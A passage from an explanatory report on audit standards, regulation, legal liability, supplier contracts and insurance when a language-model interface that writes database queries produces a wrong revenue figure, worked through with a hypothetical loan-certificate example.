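The severity of a control deficiency depends on both the likelihood and the possible size of a misstatement, and an error rate doesn't show how large the errors are. An interface that is wrong 1% of the time may be acceptable for lists that another control checks, but could be unacceptable for a figure that goes straight into the accounts. COSO suggests that companies may increasingly judge AI controls against several tolerances, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of one pass-or-fail test. These tolerances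 may help in monitoring the system, but the auditor still has to decide whether a material misstatement could get past the controls.

### What US regulators and auditors have said recently

The PCAOB has put AI on its agenda but has not yet written rules for it. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the regulator had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear principles for model validation, documentation and quality control, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In a December speech, acting chair George Botic credited AI with improving risk assessment but also raised overreliance as an issue, King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports.

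Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) describes a research project, announced that spring, on whether the PCAOB should respond to the growing use of technology by auditors and by the companies that prepare accounts. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* describes a possible further project on changes related to data and technology, including AI. Commenters on the board's priorities also wanted clear guidance. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* lists technology and AI among five general themes in 71 comment letters.

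The PCAOB has since updated its agendas (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* gives 15 December 2026 as the effective date for amendments to QC 1000, which the SEC approved on 2 November. QC 1000 covers the quality-control systems of audit firms, so it doesn't govern how a company controls its own interface.

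In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, published a practice aid on AI in audits of financial statements. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. It also advises them to look for indirect use, such as a figure that another department got from an AI tool and passed to finance.

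The practice aid also calls for auditors to distinguish AI from standard automation, because the difference may affect their assessment of risk. A natural-language interface combines the two, because a model writes the query and an ordinary database runs it. An auditor who looked only at the database might overestimate how predictable the process is. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of material misstatement and on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, the two subjects that matter most for generated queries.

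### International and UK rules

Many countries base their audit rules on the International Standards on Auditing. The standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, requires auditors to evaluate whether information from the company is reliable enough for their purposes. This includes, "as necessary in the circumstances", obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is precise and detailed enough. The wording leaves more room for judgement than AS 1105, but an auditor relying on the credit-note list would have to ask much the same questions under either standard.

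The larger difference is that an ordinary audit under the international standards doesn't include a separate opinion on internal control. Auditors may still test controls to decide how much other work to do, and they report significant deficiencies to the company's board.

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a company's board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance-sheet date, and describe any that were not. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. Listed companies that follow the Code must comply with the provision or explain why they have not. The provision does not require an auditor's opinion on the declaration.

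Provision 29 covers operational, compliance and other reporting controls as well as financial ones, and the board decides which are material. An interface could therefore matter in a UK company even if nobody uses it for the accounts, for example if the board depends on it for a monthly report of safety incidents. Companies with a December year-end will make their first declarations in early 2027, so boards still have little published practice to follow.

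The Financial Reporting Council, which is responsible for the Code, also first published guidance on AI in auditing in June 2025. The guidance covers tools that auditors use in their own work, including how to document them. It can help an audit firm that wants to query a client's ledger in plain language, but it does not set control requirements for a company that queries its own ledger this way. The council's later research suggests that companies are using AI more in corporate reporting, though cautiously and unevenly, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

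### Rules for banks

For 15 years, US banks used a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 as guidance on managing the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The replacement, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issues the same guidance to national banks and withdraws the agency's earlier version.

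A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software from its definition of a model. It therefore covers neither main part of an interface, because the language model is generative AI and the SQL that adds up the ledger lines is simple arithmetic. Banks that still describe SR 11-7 as the rule for their AI systems are out of date.

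The footnote still directs banks to use their own risk-management practices to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Several of the guidance's ideas would transfer well to an interface. One is "effective challenge", the critical examination of a model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. Another is to look at risks together when several outputs depend on the same data or assumptions, as when the figures in a report share one definition of revenue.

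In 2013, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published BCBS 239, a set of principles on risk data for the largest international banks. National supervisors decide how to apply them. Under the principles, banks should be able to produce accurate, complete and timely data on their risks, reconcile their reports to other sources, and answer unplanned requests from managers or supervisors.

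An interface could help with unplanned requests, such as one for a bank's total lending to one industry during a crisis. But under the same principles the answer has to be accurate and complete, and an urgent request leaves little time to check a new query. A bank could prepare by approving query templates for the most likely requests, leaving only the industry and the date blank.

### Which texts are binding?

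| Text | Status | Treatment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Binding on US-listed companies, with an auditor's opinion for larger ones | Not mentioned |
| AS 2201 and AS 1105 | Binding on auditors of US-listed companies | Not mentioned |
| COSO framework | The usual way to meet section 404, though companies may use another recognised framework | Not mentioned |
| COSO guidance on generative AI | Guidance | Main subject |
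| AICPA practice aid | Guidance for auditors | Main subject, along with other AI |
| ISA 500 | Binding where national rules adopt it | Not mentioned |
| UK Code, Provision 29 | Comply or explain | Not mentioned |
| Financial Reporting Council's AI guidance | Guidance for auditors | Covers auditors' own AI tools |
| Federal Reserve model-risk guidance | Guidance for banks | Excluded |
| Basel risk-data principles | Depends on the national supervisor | Not mentioned |

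None of the binding texts mentions queries written by a language model. Even COSO's guidance, which covers chat tools and AI-written code, doesn't discuss how to test a newly generated database query. The existing requirements still apply, so the credit-note list has to be complete whether an analyst, a saved report or a language model produced it.

Practical questions remain open, such as how many generated queries an auditor will want to test and how long the company should keep a copy of the data. Finance staff should settle these with the auditor before they use the interface in a control. If they wait until year-end, they may find that nobody kept the queries, and nobody can reconstruct a query from the total it returned.

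## Who is accountable when a query silently misreports?

Suppose the interface at a US-listed company leaves out the intercompany filter and gives the sales director a first-quarter revenue figure of 1,090,000, when the correct figure is 940,000. The director emails the incorrect figure to the finance manager, who copies it into a certificate for the company's bank. The loan requires at least 1,000,000 a quarter in revenue from outside customers, so the company appears to meet this requirement, and the finance chief signs the certificate. A few weeks later, the company publishes the same incorrect figure in its quarterly report.

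Accountability falls on the people and companies involved with the interface, because the law doesn't treat the interface itself as a person that can owe a duty or pay damages. Each of them owes something different.

| Party | Main duty | Owed to | What someone would normally have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Accurate loan certificates | Lender | The certificate was wrong; no fault needed |
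| Company | Accurate published reports | Investors | For damages, usually intent or extreme recklessness |
| Chief executive and finance chief | Honest certification of reports | Investors, through regulators | For criminal penalties, that they knew the report was wrong |
| Directors | Care and oversight | Company | In Delaware, usually bad faith |
| Sales director | Reasonable care at work | Employer | Carelessness or a breach of company policy |
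| Finance manager, if a professional accountant | Competence and due care | Professional body | A breach of its code of ethics |
| External auditor | An audit or review that meets the standards | Company and, within limits, investors | Work below those standards |
| Supplier | What the contract promises | Its customer | A breach of contract |

The table simplifies US law, and the details vary between states and countries.

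### Innocent error, negligence and fraud

An innocent error is one that a reasonably careful person could have made. Negligence is a failure to take that much care. Fraud involves a false statement by someone who knows it is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and wants others to rely on it. Reporting the same 1,090,000 can be any of the three, depending on what the finance chief knew and did.

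| What happened before or after the finance chief signed | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Staff followed a sensible checking procedure, which missed the error | Innocent error |
| Nobody compared the figure with the closed accounts, which were available | Negligence |
| An analyst warned that the figure included intercompany sales, and the finance chief ignored the warning | Recklessness or fraud |
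| The finance chief learned of the error after publication and hid it | Fraud from then on |

If a product's documentation tells users to verify the totals, as Sage's and Oracle's do, a company that made no checks would struggle to claim its error was innocent.

The last row has a precedent from before language models. In 2011 the SEC charged the investment firm AXA Rosenberg with fraud over an accidental coding error in its investment model. A senior official had told colleagues to keep quiet about it. The firm and its affiliates agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty.

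### The company, its lender and its investors

The lender has the simplest claim. A loan certificate is a contractual statement, and loan agreements commonly treat a materially incorrect one as a default even if the borrower believed it. The lender doesn't need to know that the company used a language model, because it only has to show that revenue from outside customers was 940,000.

The company has breached the agreement twice, first by missing the revenue requirement and then by certifying that it had met it. The interface caused only the second breach, but the company must now request a waiver late, from a lender that has less reason to trust its numbers.

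Suing the finance chief personally is harder, because signing for the company doesn't normally make the signer liable for its debts. The lender would have to show that the finance chief was negligent or committed fraud, and some courts would not allow the negligence claim at all. Knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank is also a federal crime, but making one by honest mistake is not.

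A company's legal exposure for misreporting to investors depends on who brings the case. The SEC can act against a company for filing a materially inaccurate report without proving intent. To win damages under the main US anti-fraud rule, investors must show that the error was material, that the company acted with intent or extreme recklessness, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. A missing query filter that nobody noticed would rarely meet the requirement of intent or extreme recklessness.

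### The officers who certify the accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed it and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who honestly believed the 1,090,000 figure could truthfully make these statements.

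The officers also certify some matters without the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge". According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, they take responsibility for internal controls, state that they have evaluated them, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. If nobody had examined how figures from the interface get into the quarterly report, this part of the certification could be a bigger problem than the revenue figure.

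The SEC has seldom used section 302 against honest mistakes. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a note by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, found that the cases up to then had involved an underlying fraud or another significant problem.

Section 906 adds a criminal offence. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a periodic report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Carelessness is not enough for either penalty, although a court may treat an officer who deliberately avoided learning the truth as having known it. Neither section covers the certificate to the bank, because it is not a report to investors.

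### Directors

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors rarely pay damages for carelessness because company charters usually exempt them. A shareholder normally has to show bad faith, which one wrong revenue total would not prove. Examples of bad faith include making no attempt to set up a system for overseeing financial reporting, or consciously ignoring warnings that the interface was producing wrong figures.

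Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. A board paper from the finance chief clearly qualifies. A director who queries the interface directly may not have the same protection, because the answer didn't come from an officer or employee. Directors who want a figure for a decision would be safer asking the finance chief for it.

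Other countries can be stricter. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had breached their duty of care by approving accounts that showed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The finance staff and the external auditor had also missed the error. The judge held that the directors knew enough about the company's debts to have noticed the error. By the same reasoning, a director who knew their company sold heavily to its sister companies might be expected to question a sudden 13.5% rise in revenue.

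### The employee and the accountant

The sales director owes a duty of care mainly to the employer, not to the lender or shareholders. Outsiders who lose money will normally seek compensation from the company, which is responsible for what its staff do at work. The director is more likely to face discipline than a lawsuit.

The director's share of the blame depends on the company's rules. If the company allowed answers from the interface only for informal questions, the director should have told finance where the figure came from. If it had no such rule, the finance manager bears more of the responsibility for putting an unchecked figure in a bank certificate. US law forbids anyone from knowingly circumventing a listed company's accounting controls, but a violation would require much more than pasting a number into an email.

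A finance manager who is a professional accountant also answers to a professional body. Many of these bodies base their rules on the international code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The code's provisions on technology, which took effect in December 2024, require accountants who intend to use a technology's output to exercise professional judgement about what steps to take first. Factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether the accountant or an available expert can understand and explain the technology, and whether someone has tested it for the intended use.

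The Code doesn't require every accountant to read SQL, but comparing the total with the closed accounts would probably have been a reasonable step for the bank certificate. A manager who made no comparison, had no expert to ask and knew of no testing would find it hard to show due care. The Code also requires an accountant who later discovers the error to take steps to avoid remaining associated with the misleading information. A disciplinary case can proceed even if nobody lost money.

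American accountants mostly follow the AICPA's separate code, which has similar principles of competence and care.

### The external auditor

Auditors audit the annual accounts, but for a US quarterly report they normally perform only a review, which mostly involves asking questions and comparing figures. A review could miss the error even if the auditor did nothing wrong.

The auditor has to read the commentary published with the accounts and consider whether it contradicts them. If the income statement showed 940,000 and the commentary 1,090,000, the auditor should have noticed. If both showed 1,090,000, the auditor's accountability would depend on whether the audit met professional standards, including those for testing information produced by the company.

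The company can sue its auditor for negligence, though the auditor will reply that the company's own staff made the mistake. Investors relying on the main anti-fraud rule must prove that the auditor acted intentionally or recklessly. A lender's chances of winning a claim against the auditor vary by state. New York, for example, requires a relationship between lender and auditor close to a contract.

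### When must the company restate its accounts?

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. Whether one is needed depends on where the wrong figure appeared and whether the error was material. The cause of the error makes no difference, so a faulty query, a typing mistake and a fraud all lead to the same correction.

| Where 1,090,000 appeared | Usual correction |
|---|---|
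| Loan certificate only | A corrected certificate for the lender |
| Commentary, with correct accounts | Corrected text, in an amended report if the error matters to investors |
| Accounts, and the error is material to them | Restated accounts |
| Accounts, but the error is too small to matter | A correction in later accounts |

In the third case, a US-listed company must also file a warning that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, within four business days of reaching that conclusion. International accounting standards likewise require companies to correct material errors by restating the earlier figures.

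Intercompany sales can complicate the judgement about materiality. If the group's accounts included the 150,000 as revenue in one company and as a cost in another, profit might be correct. Someone who looked only at profit could call the error immaterial, but revenue would still appear to have grown, and the missed loan condition would stay hidden.

Executives can lose money after a restatement even if they did nothing wrong. Under stock-exchange rules that took effect in late 2023, US-listed companies have to recover bonuses that executives would not have received on the corrected figures. If the finance chief received a $50,000 bonus because revenue appeared to grow, the company has to reclaim it, whether the error came from fraud or from a query that left out a filter.

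### What suppliers promise in their contracts

A company that has paid for such an error may want to recover the money from the supplier, but standard contracts make this difficult. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for checking answers | Customer, who must also tell users to check | Customer, who is "solely responsible" |
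| Promise that answers are accurate | None | None |
| Lost profits | Excluded, with one exception | Excluded, with exceptions |
| Most the supplier will pay | The previous 12 months' fees, with one exception | The previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

Anthropic states that factual claims in its models' output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy" and disclaims any promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI's disclaimer was still in force in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to contract terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* also lists the 12-month cap.

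Suppose the company pays 24,000 a year and the wrong certificate costs it 300,000 in bank charges and lost business. Even if the company proved a breach of contract, it could recover at most 24,000, and nothing for lost profits. OpenAI's limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms list no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits. California law governs them for most customers outside Europe, and it doesn't let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud.

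Both suppliers promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that an answer infringes someone's copyright, but not against a lender's complaint about a revenue figure. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to this promise, which is the only exception to Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's agreement also requires the customer to protect OpenAI against outsiders' claims about the customer's content, which includes the model's answers.

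The company may have no contract with the model's developer. If it bought the interface from an accounting-software firm that uses someone else's model, it can claim only against that firm, subject to that firm's limits on liability. The firm could then try to recover from the developer, under terms like those above.

OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation. If an interface supplier gave the same warranty and documented that its software always applies the filters in an approved definition, a missing intercompany filter could be a breach. The supplier can also test whether its software applies those filters, but it can't promise that a model will always understand what a user meant by "revenue".

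### What Moffatt v. Air Canada and the Deloitte refund established

The best-known ruling on a wrong answer from a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the same website said the airline didn't accept applications after travel.

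The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

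The decision supports the view that a company can't blame its own software when an outsider relies on the software's answer. This adds little for the lender in the example, because the loan agreement already makes the company responsible. The ruling doesn't help the company against its supplier, since the chatbot's maker was not part of the case. It also doesn't settle how far a disclaimer can protect a company, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't provide them, so the tribunal found the defence unproven.

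The tribunal also had no information about what kind of chatbot the airline used. Business Law Today notes that its decision isn't a court judgment. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the problem "rather superficially analyzed". A finance manager might find it harder than a grieving passenger to show that relying on an unchecked answer was reasonable.

The Deloitte refund in Australia is an even weaker precedent, because it was an agreement between a consulting firm and its client. Deloitte returned more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports. Its report contained faulty references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government department said the substance of the review remained. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* says Deloitte disclosed that it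 had used GPT-4o but didn't directly attribute the errors to it.

The refund shows that a client may get part of its fee back when a professional firm delivers careless work. It doesn't establish what the firm would owe a client that lost money by acting on a wrong figure, or whether the firm could recover anything from the model's supplier.

A US case about a supplier's own claims bears more directly on accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it scored 53% in independent testing. The company had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support. A supplier of financial interfaces would run a similar risk if it advertised an invented accuracy figure, but most suppliers avoid this risk because they publish no figure.

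No court appears to have issued a reported judgment yet on a wrong ledger figure from a language model, so lawyers have to reason from ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and securities fraud.

### European law

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), might seem to help because it makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence, counts software as a product, and prevents manufacturers from excluding this liability by contract. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

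The company in the example still couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used professionally. The directive's recitals, which explain its rules, add that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage, such as a higher interest rate after a breached loan condition. A private investor who lost money on the company's shares would therefore be excluded too.

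The directive also defines a defect as a lack of safety, so an interface that returns the wrong revenue may be a poor product without being defective. The directive leaves other national rules in place, so the company can still sue under its contract or for negligence where national law allows it.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI, but doesn't give a business a right to damages for a wrong figure. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not reporting a company's revenue. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations, which could be useful evidence in a dispute. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

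### Will insurance pay?

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would include a model that writes SQL.

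These exclusions would seldom matter to the company in the example, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property and would not normally pay for a wrong revenue figure even without them. More relevant are directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an "absolute" AI exclusion, according to the blog Smart Insurance AI (2026). It would exclude coverage for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. If a court read those words broadly, an insurer could refuse to defend officers against a shareholder lawsuit over an entire annual report because one figure in it came from a natural-language interface.

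Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that filings for AI exclusions were increasing but that nobody yet knew how broadly insurers would apply them. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, sometimes by changing definitions rather than adding an obvious exclusion, and that a claim could end up covered by no policy. A company should therefore ask its broker before renewal which policy would apply if a wrong figure reached its lender.

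### Should suppliers bear part of the loss?

One argument for leaving the whole loss with the company is that it decides what "revenue" means, holds the closed accounts, and chooses whether to use an answer in a meeting or in a bank certificate. The supplier sees none of this. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted in CFO Dive, advises firms to review AI output "as if it were prepared by an intern or new hire", and a company is still bound by its loan agreement when an intern makes the mistake.

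Suppliers would also have to charge for the risk. If 1,000 customers each pay 24,000 a year, one loss of 300,000 would add only 300 to each customer's bill. But one faulty model update could cause the same error at many companies in the same month. A hundred such losses would total 30 million, more than the 24 million the supplier collects in a year. Customers who use the interface only for casual questions would help pay for the losses of those who put unchecked answers in loan certificates.

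The intern comparison has a weakness, though. An employer chooses its interns, can ask them how they got a figure, and notices when one is replaced. A supplier can replace a model without the customer's agreement. The supplier can also run the same tests on every version and compare failures across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees, it has less reason to spend money finding errors that cost customers far more.

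Suppliers' marketing can also encourage uses that their own warnings advise against. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) promotes the assistant to finance professionals under the heading "Grounded in data you trust". Microsoft's support page for a different feature, the COPILOT function that works inside spreadsheet cells, advised against using it for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility", according to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*. The warning doesn't apply to the whole product, but a finance manager could easily miss the distinction.

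Much depends on why the figure was wrong.

| Cause of the 1,090,000 | Who was better placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The company's definition of revenue omitted the intercompany filter | Company |
| The software failed to apply a filter that the definition contained | Supplier |
| An unannounced model update changed the query | Supplier |
| The reply described the total as "external revenue", although the query included intercompany sales | Supplier |
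| Nobody compared the total with the closed accounts | Company |

The last row can apply alongside any of the others, so the two sides will often share the blame. If there is no trace, they may not be able to tell which row applies.

The most workable arrangement is for the company to remain fully responsible to its lender and investors, because they dealt with the company and can't investigate its software. The company and its software supplier would then divide the loss according to what each controlled. A supplier can reasonably agree to announce model changes in advance and to accept a higher liability cap for failures in software that is supposed to enforce a definition, but not to guarantee the answer to every question staff might type.

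Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms. A small company will usually have to accept the standard ones, and should assume it will bear any loss when deciding how far to rely on the interface.
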